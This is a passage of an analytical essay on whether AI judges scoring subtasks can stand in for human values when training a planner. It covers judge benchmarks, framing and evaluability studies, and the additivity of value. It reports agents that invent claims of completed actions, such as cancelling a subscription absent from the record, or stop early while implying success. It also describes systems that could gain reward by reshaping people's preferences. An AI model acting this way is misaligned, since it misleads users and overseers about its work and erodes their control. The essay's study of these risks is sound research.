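Finding where a run first went wrong was harder. Gemini's answer matched the human one in only 65.8% of runs. This figure somewhat overstates Gemini's ability to locate errors, since it includes runs in which Gemini and the experts agreed that there was no error. In the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy on steps fell by 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22. Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake makes the later steps visibly wrong but is itself hard to locate. They give no human score for this measure, so their results don't show how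 far Gemini is behind people. Locating the first error matters for training a planner because a judge that marks down the wrong subtask teaches the planner to change the wrong thing.

Gemini and Qwen both marked steps +1 too often, whatever the correct label was. Qwen did this more, and Fan and colleagues identify these false approvals as the main reason for its lower accuracy. The errors that models missed included small factual mistakes and breaches of written policy buried in long messages. Less often, models invented constraints and marked good steps down. *OmniStepBench* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar finding, in which judges inferred success from plausible output without checking the record of what the agent had done.

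Both models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often mistook for useful ones. Whether an exploratory step was useful often becomes clear only later, when the agent uses what it found or doesn't. Under Mai and colleagues' sum, a judge with this weakness would give the planner points for adding subtasks that achieve nothing.

Another experiment tested the rule of carrying errors forward. Three judge models picked the best of eight attempts at each web-research task, first by whether the attempt seemed to succeed and then by the quality of its steps. In one version they carried errors forward, and in the other they judged each step independently. The table shows the share of tasks for which the chosen attempt was correct.

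| Judge | Errors carried forward | Steps judged independently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 49.1% | 52.8% |

The two stronger judges did better when they carried errors forward. But the percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 tasks, which would make the differences seven, three and two tasks. If the pattern holds in larger tests, it suggests a weakness in a framework where the judge scores each partial solution separately. The planner would lose points only once for an error in one subtask, and later subtasks that built on it could still get full marks.

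The evidence is more favourable for the framework's first step, in which people train the judge. Fan and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled runs, and its accuracy on steps from the remaining 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task has five runs, so some of those 200 may have come from tasks the model saw in training, and the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

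### Newer judges and subgoals

The models that Fan and colleagues tested are now several generations old. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, on material closer to partial solutions. The study split 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each depending on earlier ones. For every step an agent took, people recorded which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

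The researchers scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of a judge's flags that are right with the share of real cases it flags. They averaged the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge could not do well by always giving the more common answer. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The human scores appear to come from comparing each annotator with an experienced reviewer who labelled the same run independently.

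| Question about each step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Whether this judge is human-level depends on the question. It was nearly as good as people at recognising a finished subgoal but 30 points worse at recognising an impossible one. People called the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases and the judge in 5.1%, which looks like another form of the bias towards approval. More reasoning did not help, since the same model with reasoning switched off called 9.7% infeasible and scored 67.5 at recognising impossible subgoals.

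Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. An option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right menu, and a piece of code can add both a feature and a bug. Subjectivity is probably part of the explanation, since people also agreed less on these questions. But their kappa on feasibility was still 0.847, so the question had an answer that trained people could usually find and the judge often missed. Judging whether a step respects someone's wishes seems more like judging feasibility or progress than like checking that a subgoal is finished.

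### Faults that leave the result unchanged

The main argument for judging the parts of a task is that some faults never show in the result. Mohammadi tested this with a simulated customer-support desk. A written procedure required the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. Mohammadi generated correct runs with a script that always followed the procedure, then inserted one fault into each of several copies, producing 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might refund the correct amount without checking eligibility.

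A judge built on Qwen2.5, a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, first saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Depending on the type, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged. This looks like partial detection, but the judge was reading the same text in the faulty runs as in the clean ones, and it flagged both equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the false alarms:

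$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}] - \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{the clean run it came from}].$$

For these faults $\Delta$ was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs, so $\Delta$ was 1. The instructions mattered as well as the information. In a later version of the experiment, a judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply reached a $\Delta$ of 0.69.

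This is good evidence that a judge assessing parts of a solution can catch errors that a check on the complete solution would miss. A verifier that checked only the amount refunded would have approved the refund even though it was issued without an eligibility check.

The step-checking judge's verdict on unsupported statements to customers, however, depended almost entirely on which statement the agent made. In 50 of the runs, the agent's reply ended with an invented promise or claim, in one of four wordings. The judge flagged one wording, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one of the runs it missed, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge went through all six steps and called the run clean with a stated confidence of 0.92. Mai and colleagues assume in a footnote that their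 judge would not behave like this.

A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults but could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. It would have ranked above the 14-billion-parameter judge on a test that measured only the share of faults caught.

Inserted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model itself act as the agent in 60 runs, and automatic checks found faults in 13 of them. The step-checking judge flagged six of those 13, along with four of the 47 runs that had passed the checks. In all seven it missed, the agent stopped early with a reply that read as if the matter were resolved. As in Mai and colleagues' algorithm, the judge was scoring its own work, but 13 faulty runs from one small model are too few to show how well larger models would do.

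### Side effects

Side effects, such as the seventeen surplus restaurant bookings, bear more directly on human values than correctness does. Subramanian tested stronger models' judgments of side effects on 292 web-agent runs. Experts had recorded whether the agent in each run succeeded, repeated actions unnecessarily, or caused unintended side effects.

The four generative judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, recognised needless repetition well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, but scored between 27% and 34% on side effects. Haiku scored highest on side effects despite being the weakest of the four on JudgeBench, so general ability did not seem to help.

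Only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects, which makes these figures very uncertain. A judge that caught eight of the 19 and raised 27 false alarms would have an F1 of about 30%, and catching one more would raise it to about 33%. The ranking of the four judges therefore means little. Their low scores are more informative, although the judges did detect something, since flagging every run would have scored only 12%. They may also have lacked information that people had. They saw no screenshots, and the text they received cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step and the final page to 12,000, so a side effect in the middle of a run might have left no trace. These judges did poorly under these conditions, but without a human score for comparison, we can't tell how much better a person would have done.

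### What the labels leave out

Most of the labels in these benchmarks record whether a step was correct and moved the task forward. In AgentProcessBench, a "harmful" step is mainly one that harms progress. Under its instructions, judges give +1 to a step that carries out a user's specific request, even if the request departs from the overall objective. An agent could earn +1 for passing on a guest's medical details at the user's request, unless a written policy forbade it. Breaches of such policies get −1, but so do factual errors and misused tools, so the overall accuracy doesn't show how well judges recognise the breaches.

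Wang and colleagues had the company that supplied their annotators remove tasks with safety concerns before labelling began. This sensible precaution probably removed many of the cases in which a step could be technically correct but still unacceptable. Mohammadi's example of a skipped eligibility check is closer to what Mai and colleagues need, because the result is right but the conduct is wrong. But the judge in that example could refer to the procedure, and people rarely write down what they value in that much detail.

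None of these benchmarks includes labels for the same value in different kinds of subtask, so none would reveal a judge that objected to a disclosure in one kind of subtask but overlooked it in another.

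## The human standard is inconsistent, divided and changing

A benchmark that tested the same value in different kinds of subtask would need human labels, and people may not be consistent across subtasks either. The definition of fidelity assumes that each partial solution has a single reference score, $h(s,t)$. But psychologists have found that people's judgment of an option often depends on what they see next to it and what they saw before it. People also disagree with one another, and their values change. Some of this variation is noise that averages out when enough people answer. The rest is systematic, so it is unclear what a judge that "matches human values" should output.

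### Two sensible choices can combine into a bad one

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to look at two decisions about money before answering either. The percentages show the share of students who chose each option.

| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | A: a sure gain of 240 dollars (84%) | B: a 25% chance to gain 1,000 dollars, otherwise nothing (16%) |
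| Losses | C: a sure loss of 750 dollars (13%) | D: a 75% chance to lose 1,000 dollars, otherwise nothing (87%) |

Of the students, 73% chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760. B and C give a 25% chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 750, which is 10 dollars better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman offered these combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose B and C.

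They attribute this to people treating gains and losses differently. Most would rather have a sure gain than gamble for a larger one, but would rather gamble than accept a sure loss. Each preference seems reasonable, and the problem appears only when someone adds up the results, which the students apparently did not do. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

A judge that copied these students perfectly would have full fidelity on the parts, but it would approve A and D, a combination that everyone rejects when they see it whole. In the example of the eighteen restaurant bookings, the planner caused the harm by putting harmless steps in a bad order. Here the parts don't interact, because the payoffs simply add, so the lack of part-whole agreement is in the human verdicts themselves.

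The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Tversky and Kahneman designed the gambles to expose the effect, and the loss is only 10 dollars on stakes of several hundred. But the students saw both decisions together and had only two results to add. Someone who assesses one subtask out of twenty is much less likely to notice such a loss.

### Verdicts on one option at a time

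The judge in Mai and colleagues' algorithm scores partial solutions separately, while the planner's training depends on which plan scores higher. People often judge options differently when they see them separately than when they compare them. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and the rest saw only one. The table gives the average salary they would offer, in dollars, as reported in a later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999).

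| | More experience | Better grades |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | 33,200 | 31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | 26,800 | 32,700 |

The difference between the two rows was statistically clear, although the preference for experience in the first row was weak on its own ($p = 0.1$). Hsee's explanation is that the students knew what a good grade was but not whether 70 programs was a lot, so they gave experience little weight until a second candidate provided a comparison.

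The same thing can happen with fairness. Hsee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people evaluated settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. Of those who compared two settlements, 75% found 600 dollars for themselves and 800 for the neighbour more acceptable than 500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. An unequal split looks bad by itself, but it is hard to tell whether 600 dollars is a good result without a comparison.

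The common-scale weight $w_k$ that people give a value depends on how easily they can gauge it in isolation. A rater who sees only a booking message can easily tell whether it is rude, but will find it much harder to tell whether it contains an unusually large amount of personal information. People who label parts separately would therefore probably give too much weight to politeness and too little to privacy, and a judge trained on their labels would learn the same weights.

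The size of a point also depends on what the rater knows. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. When the students knew nothing about the entrance exam except that higher was better, raising the applicant's exam score from 1,100 to 1,400 raised the average rating by 0.7 points. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the same change raised it by 5.3 points. The 0.7-point increase was within the margin of error, so the ratio of about seven between the two increases is rough. But a much smaller distortion could make the judge pick the wrong plan in the earlier two-plan example.

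This inconsistency may have an easy remedy. In another of Hsee's experiments, students priced two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. The usual reversal appeared when students had only a technical figure for distortion to judge the sound by, but vanished when they also learned the best and worst figures on the market. Developers could show human raters and the judge examples of very good and very bad conduct for each value. But they would need to know the range of conduct to choose these examples, and that range may be unknown for subtasks that a planner has just invented.

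Side-by-side comparison is sometimes the better standard, but not always. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which is plainly right, because they could throw the broken pieces away. It is less clear who was right in the neighbour dispute. Someone might think that the comparison drew attention to the extra 100 dollars and away from a fairness concern that should have decided the matter.

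### Order and wording affect experts too

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected moral philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Most people object to pushing the man, and they tend to condemn flipping the switch too if they read about pushing the man first, whereas they tend to accept it if they read the switch case first.

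The order of the scenarios also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterward, even though they had all read the same scenarios by then. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw the push case first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of scenarios to push opinion the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Ethics specialists with doctorates were no steadier, at 62% and 29%.

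The finding about stated principles did not hold up in a larger study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, support for the doctrine was 59% in one order and 62% in the other, which is no real difference. People's stated principles may therefore be more stable than the first study suggested. This matters because an obvious fix is to have people agree on general principles and have the judge apply them to every subtask, which would work less well if those principles were unstable.

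The order of the cases affected participants' verdicts. Across both groups, 24% rated pushing and switching as equally bad or good when the switch case came first, and 45% did when it came second. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest. They were less likely to rate the cases equally (39%, against 54% of the others), but the order influenced them just as much.

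Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Among philosophers who answered this kind of question first, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% when they described how many would be saved.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly more reason for optimism. They tested five kinds of misleading framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. By a strict statistical test, one of the five affected the philosophers and two affected the laypeople. But the overall difference between the groups was not significant, and Wiegmann acknowledged that the laypeople's second effect would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

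Philosophers write about these dilemmas because they are hard, and most subtasks are easier. Even within the 2015 study, order affected the clearer case less. The average rating of pushing the man changed by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, while that of flipping the switch changed by a full point. If that pattern is general, order mostly changes verdicts near the pass mark. This would do limited harm to the weak version of the assumption, which concerns only whether parts pass. It would do more harm to the strong version, because a one-point shift changes the planner's reward wherever it occurs on the scale.

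### A majority can accept every part and reject the whole

Suppose every rater is perfectly consistent, but they disagree with one another. Three people assess a plan for the group dinner. The plan has two parts, a message asking the guests about their diets and a choice of restaurant. Each person accepts the plan only if they accept both parts.

| | Message | Restaurant | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
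| First person | accept | accept | accept |
| Second person | accept | reject | reject |
| Third person | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

Two of the three accept the message, two accept the restaurant, and two reject the plan. If the reference standard is the majority verdict, a judge that matches it on both parts will approve a plan that the majority rejects.

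Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, give each person the same influence, treat each question the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group verdicts. A group can avoid contradiction by voting only on the parts or only on the whole, but the two methods can give opposite results. Mai and colleagues' framework has to rely on the parts because it is meant for cases where nobody can assess the whole.

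The problem can get worse as the number of parts grows. If ten people assess ten parts and each objects to a different one, every part has 90% approval and nobody accepts the plan. More generally, if at most a share $r$ of people reject any one of $n$ parts, then up to $nr$ of them may reject at least one part. To guarantee that a majority accepts the whole, developers would need

$$r < \frac{1}{2n}.$$

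With ten parts, majority verdicts are guaranteed to be consistent only if fewer than 5% of people object to each part. That limit assumes the worst case, in which different people object to each part. If the same few people object to every part, the majority verdicts stay consistent. How much objections would overlap on real subtasks is an empirical question.

Averaging scores instead of counting votes avoids the contradiction, provided that each person's score for the whole is the sum of their scores for the parts. With $m$ people, and $h_j$ as the score given by person $j$,

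$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_j(s_i,t_i) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j(s_i,t_i).$$

This is a point in favour of the sum in Mai and colleagues' reward. But summing works only if one person's points mean the same as another's. Otherwise a rater who uses the full range of the scale has more influence than one who stays near the middle, regardless of what either cares about. Comparing points between people is the original form of the problem that Blackorby and Bossert surveyed.

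*A Moral Imperative* (2024), a paper on keeping language models aligned as values change, stresses that values vary widely between cultures and individuals. Developers who choose a group of raters are therefore partly choosing the values, and they cannot use an agreement statistic to decide which group to choose.

### When experts disagree or share a mistake

Unlike disagreement, a mistake that everyone shares does not show up in the data, and it could produce an excellent kappa. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed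 that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. A judge trained to match those physicists would have learned the same error.

Physics recovered because experiments eventually contradicted the theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test. They also argue that AI alignment research cannot rely on it, because a mistaken approval could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. Value judgements seem even harder to correct this way, since it isn't obvious what experiment would show that people had been giving privacy too little weight.

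Splitting a task does not remove these judgements. Bowkis and colleagues reply that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. That is a fair reason to prefer it to judging everything at once, but it is less convincing when most of the difficulty is in one part. If the hard question in a safety assessment is how to weigh the evidence, separating out the easy questions leaves a subtask almost as hard as the original. Judging many slightly easier parts also gives people many chances to make a mistake.

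They suggest studying the problem with tasks that are hard for laypeople but easy for experts, so that the experts' answers can be treated as correct. This would show whether a method helps weak judges, but not whether it corrects errors that the experts share.

People's verdicts may also depend on the AI they are supposed to check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then saw the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

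GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74% without its suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Doing research made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Several said they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was correct.

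Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had done better than both unaided people and the AI alone. On the factual questions, longer conversations tended to end in wrong answers. This suggests that people may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can produce good scores without any real checking, but it stops working as oversight once the model knows more than the person about nearly everything.

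Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of assistance, on factual questions that were difficult for non-experts. Mai and colleagues want feedback on tasks of ordinary human difficulty, where people should be better at catching errors. But they suggest training the judge with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers that an AI has already written. If seeing an answer makes people more inclined to accept it, the reference standard partly reflects the model it is used to test.

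Little research shows how to reduce such errors in training data. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four methods as open questions: pooling several raters' answers, weighting answers by confidence, letting raters discuss their preferences, and giving them more time to reflect. Pooling will help most with errors that differ from person to person. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue more broadly, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, that researchers have paid little attention to the psychology of the human judgements on which alignment depends.

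### Copy people or correct them

A judge that copies people's verdicts also copies their inconsistency. Correcting the inconsistency means departing from their verdicts, and the judge then needs some other standard for deciding which departures are improvements. Mai and colleagues' assumption does not specify whether the judge should copy the inconsistency or correct it. They would probably say that the judge should be consistent, but the training they propose rewards it for giving the verdicts people actually give.

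In the paired gambles, a judge that valued each gamble by its average payoff would prefer B, worth 250 dollars, to A, worth 240, and would be indifferent between C and D. It would never prefer A and D together to B and C together. But it would disagree with the 84% of people who chose A, and a benchmark built from people's separate choices would count that as an error. Close agreement with raw verdicts is therefore not always desirable, and a low score may mean that the judge is wrong or that it is more consistent than its raters.

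The best reply is that developers should use considered verdicts, meaning those that informed people reach after reflection, or the verdicts of relevant experts, because people's first reactions were never supposed to be the standard. This works very well in some of these experiments. Everyone chose the better pair of gambles once they could see the totals, and the CD-player reversal disappeared once people knew the range. Training and clear instructions probably help with practical questions too, since AgentProcessBench's expert labellers often agreed.

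This reply has two difficulties. First, people corrected their choice of gambles by looking at the combination, not by thinking harder about each part, and the framework assumes that looking at the combination is impossible for hard tasks. Second, reflection does not always lead to one answer, as the 2015 study of philosophers shows. Fifteen seconds is admittedly a short time, and longer deliberation might do more. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest training with feedback, social support, and changes to how choices are presented. But training with feedback needs someone who knows which verdict was right, and people dispute that in the switch case.

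So considered verdicts are a good standard where people recognise a mistake once someone points it out, but a doubtful one otherwise. For the remaining cases, developers could present each item in every order and in several wordings and use the average. The average would be stable by construction, but it might be a verdict that nobody holds. A more cautious option would be to label these items as contested and have the judge refer them to people instead of scoring them. Mai and colleagues' reward needs a score for every part, so developers would have to change the algorithm. They would also need a rule to stop the planner from avoiding bad scores by producing contested parts.

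### Following values as they change

Mai and colleagues rely on regularly retraining the judge to keep up with changing values. Suppose a series of data leaks makes people more protective of medical information. They start to mark down messages that mention a guest's illness, the judge learns to do the same, and the planner loses points for plans that disclose it. Mai and colleagues expect such changes to spread through the system without complete retraining.

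This requires the new value to appear in the human-level tasks and then carry over to every kind of subtask. If it carries over unevenly, retraining can make a consistent judge inconsistent. For example, the judge might apply the new value to messages to guests and the old one to messages to restaurants.

Developers also have to decide whether a changed verdict reflects a changed value. Verdicts might also change because people have learned new facts, the raters are different, or the questions came in another order. If a developer had surveyed philosophers about double effect in 2012 and repeated the survey with the scenarios in reverse order, support could have fallen from 62% to 46% without anyone's values changing. A judge retrained on the second survey would have learned to reproduce an effect of question order.

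Developers could ask the same people the same questions repeatedly over a short period, in random order, to measure how much their verdicts vary when their values presumably haven't changed. They could then update the judge only when a shift in verdicts was clearly larger than this variation. Little is known about how much verdicts normally vary. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, notes that people often regard stability as a defining feature of moral judgement but that few researchers had tested whether it is stable.

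Even a real and lasting change may be a mistake. People might stop objecting to surveillance because they have thought about its benefits, or because they are tired of objecting. If the judge follows them in both cases, people keep control of the system, which is what Mai and colleagues want. If it follows them only when they have good reasons, it needs a standard beyond their verdicts, as it does when it corrects an inconsistency between subtasks.

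The hardest case is when AI causes the change. Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for influencing them. A system rewarded when people are satisfied can increase its reward by doing better work or by making people easier to satisfy. They compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change and found that each one either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious about acting. For example, always using people's original preferences would prevent them from changing their minds, while using their later preferences could reward the system for having changed those preferences.

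Mai and colleagues' algorithm has some protection against this. The judge that rewards the planner for each task stays fixed during that round of training, so the planner gains nothing directly from changing what people will want next year. But AI can influence people without any incentive to do so. People who use AI systems every day may come to accept how the systems handle privacy simply because they are used to it, and their next round of feedback will train the judge to accept it too. The judge's own earlier standards would then have caused some of the apparent change in human values. Developers could detect part of this effect by asking some raters for a verdict before they see any AI answer. That would not reveal influence that had built up over months of use, because by then AI might have influenced nearly everyone.

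## Whether a partial solution can be judged on its own

Even if people's values were settled, consistent and free of AI influence, and a judge had learned them perfectly, there might be no correct score for a partial solution, because its value can depend on parts the judge doesn't see. For example, a planner might split a patient's care into two subtasks, treating pain and treating an infection. The judge could correctly approve each prescription because each drug is safe alone, and the patient could still be harmed because the drugs are dangerous together.

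### Interaction between parts

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that leaving the patient untreated is worth 0, the first drug alone 3, the second alone 2, and both together −10. The judge's scores add up to 5, which is 15 points too high, although neither score is wrong. The missing 15 points are an interaction, a gain or loss that exists only when both parts are present. In general, the value of a complete solution is

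$$V(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\sum_i v_i(s_i)+\sum_{i<j} I_{ij}(s_i,s_j)+\cdots,$$

where $v_i$ is the value of a part by itself, $I_{ij}$ is the interaction between two parts, and the dots stand for interactions among three or more. The judge's scores in Mai and colleagues' reward can cover only the first sum. A plan with ten parts has 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more parts that could interact. Most of these interactions are probably zero, but the scores don't reveal which ones aren't.

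Interactions between subtasks can also make one of them better. Deleting a database is terrible by itself but may be harmless right after a subtask that backs it up. A judge that sees only the deletion will reject a good plan.

Adding scores still works if the interactions are small. If they total between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ for every plan, then a plan whose parts are worth over $2\eta$ more than another's is the better plan. Whether adding scores works for a given kind of task therefore depends on how large the interactions are compared with the differences between plans.

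### When an additive score exists

Economists have worked out exactly when a ranking of wholes can come from adding up scores for the parts. Suppose a plan has a fixed list of slots, one for each subtask, and people can rank all the ways of filling them. A group of slots is separable if people rank the ways of filling it in the same order however the other slots are filled. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three slots matter and every group of slots is separable, there are scores $v_i$ such that

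$$V(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\sum_i v_i(s_i)$$

ranks the plans as people do. The proof also assumes that the ranking is complete and has no cycles or sudden jumps, and that the options in each slot vary continuously. With only two slots, it needs a further condition.

W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that we don't need to check every group for separability. Suppose each slot matters however the others are filled. Then if two overlapping groups are separable, so are their union, their overlap and the parts outside the overlap. For ten slots, checking the nine neighbouring pairs is therefore enough.

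The drugs fail the simplest version of this test. Prescribing the first drug is better than withholding it if the second isn't prescribed, but worse if it is. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* mentions a further requirement, that every option in one slot can occur with every option in the others. Many tasks don't meet it. In the group dinner, for example, the choice of restaurant limits which tables anyone can book.

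The theorem says only that suitable scores exist, not that a judge will produce them, and the judge would still need a common unit.

Sometimes no way of scoring the parts separately can work. Suppose one subtask writes a dose on a prescription and another writes it in the nurse's instructions, and either can use milligrams or millilitres. The plan is safe only if the units match, so the nurse's instructions must score higher in whichever unit the prescription uses. A score based on the instructions alone can't do this, because it doesn't depend on the prescription. A veto fails too, because each part is acceptable in either unit.

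Keeling describes another case with the same structure. A bomb goes off if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different switch, so people should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards. Keeling proves that no weights on the two break-ins give the right answer in all four cases.

### The philosophical case against adding

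Philosophers have argued about this since G. E. Moore claimed in 1903 that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) summarises one of his examples, pleasure in someone else's suffering. The argument concerns intrinsic value, the value something has in itself, apart from its effects.

1. The intrinsic value of a thing depends only on what the thing is like in itself, so it is the same in every setting.
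2. Pleasure is intrinsically good and suffering is intrinsically bad.
3. When one person enjoys another's suffering, the situation is at least as bad as the suffering alone.
4. The whole is therefore worse than the sum of its parts.

If the suffering is worth −10 and the pleasure 4, the sum is −6, but the whole is worth −10 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains that G. E. Moore had to conclude this because he accepted the first premise. He would not say that the pleasure's object made it bad, so he attributed the badness to the combination.

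To find a thing's intrinsic value, G. E. Moore asked what it would be worth if it existed absolutely alone. A course handout, *Intrinsic value* (2026), calls this the isolation test. Mai and colleagues' judge does something very similar when it scores a partial solution by itself. If Moore is right, the sum of the judge's scores could be wrong even if each score is correct.

*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticises a common way of finding out how much a factor matters. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) explains the criticism with an example from James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The only difference is that one man kills and the other lets someone die, yet the two cases seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that this difference doesn't matter here, and therefore doesn't matter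 in euthanasia either.

Kagan objects to the last step, which assumes that a factor contributes the same amount everywhere. If factors combine in some other way, such as by multiplying, a factor that makes no difference in one case can make a large difference in another. Likewise, if people don't mind a disclosure in one subtask, developers training a judge can't conclude that people wouldn't mind it in another.

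Jonathan Dancy, a holist about reasons, goes further and denies that a consideration always counts in the same direction. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy also discusses Derek Parfit's puzzling remark that when extra people are added to a world, the resulting inequality is a bad feature of the outcome but doesn't make the outcome worse.

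G. E. Moore and Dancy can agree about the value of every whole, since Moore adds a value for the combination and Dancy changes the value of the part. But they would disagree about what goes wrong when a judge scores a part in isolation. On Moore's view, the scores are correct but leave out the value of the combination. If Dancy's view extends from reasons to values, there may be no correct score to give until the judge knows the context.

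### How defenders of adding reply

Defenders usually reply that their critics have chosen the wrong parts. In the bomb case, as Keeling reports, they can say that the reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not that a particular villain got past the guards. Some, including Roger Crisp, claim only that the most basic reasons add up. Wolfgang Schwarz responds similarly to the claim that happiness is good for virtuous people but not for vicious ones. He suggests that what matters is people getting what they deserve, which can be added to other goods. He treats additivity as a constraint on how we should describe our values. In Michael Zimmerman's version, as Heathwood describes it, "being pleased" is too incomplete a state to have value, but being pleased by a particular fact can have value.

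These replies seem reasonable as philosophy, but they don't help a judge that sees one part at a time, because the right "part" is often a fact about the combination. In the medical example, that fact is that the patient takes no drugs that harm each other, and a judge can't learn it from either prescription alone. A practical fix based on these replies is to make checking the two prescriptions against each other a separate subtask, which a human-level judge could probably score well. For ten parts, 45 such checks would cover every pair, but not interactions among three or more parts.

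Brown defends additivity differently, arguing that many supposed counterexamples count overlapping parts twice. If the parts don't overlap, we can always work backwards from the values of the wholes to values for the parts that add up correctly. For example, take three possible outcomes worth 10, 6 and 4. Brown's smallest parts are statements that each rule out one outcome. Suppose ruling out the first outcome is worth 0, the second 4 and the third 6. The first outcome occurs when the other two are ruled out, so its value is 4 + 6 = 10. Likewise, the second is worth 0 + 6 = 6 and the third 0 + 4 = 4.

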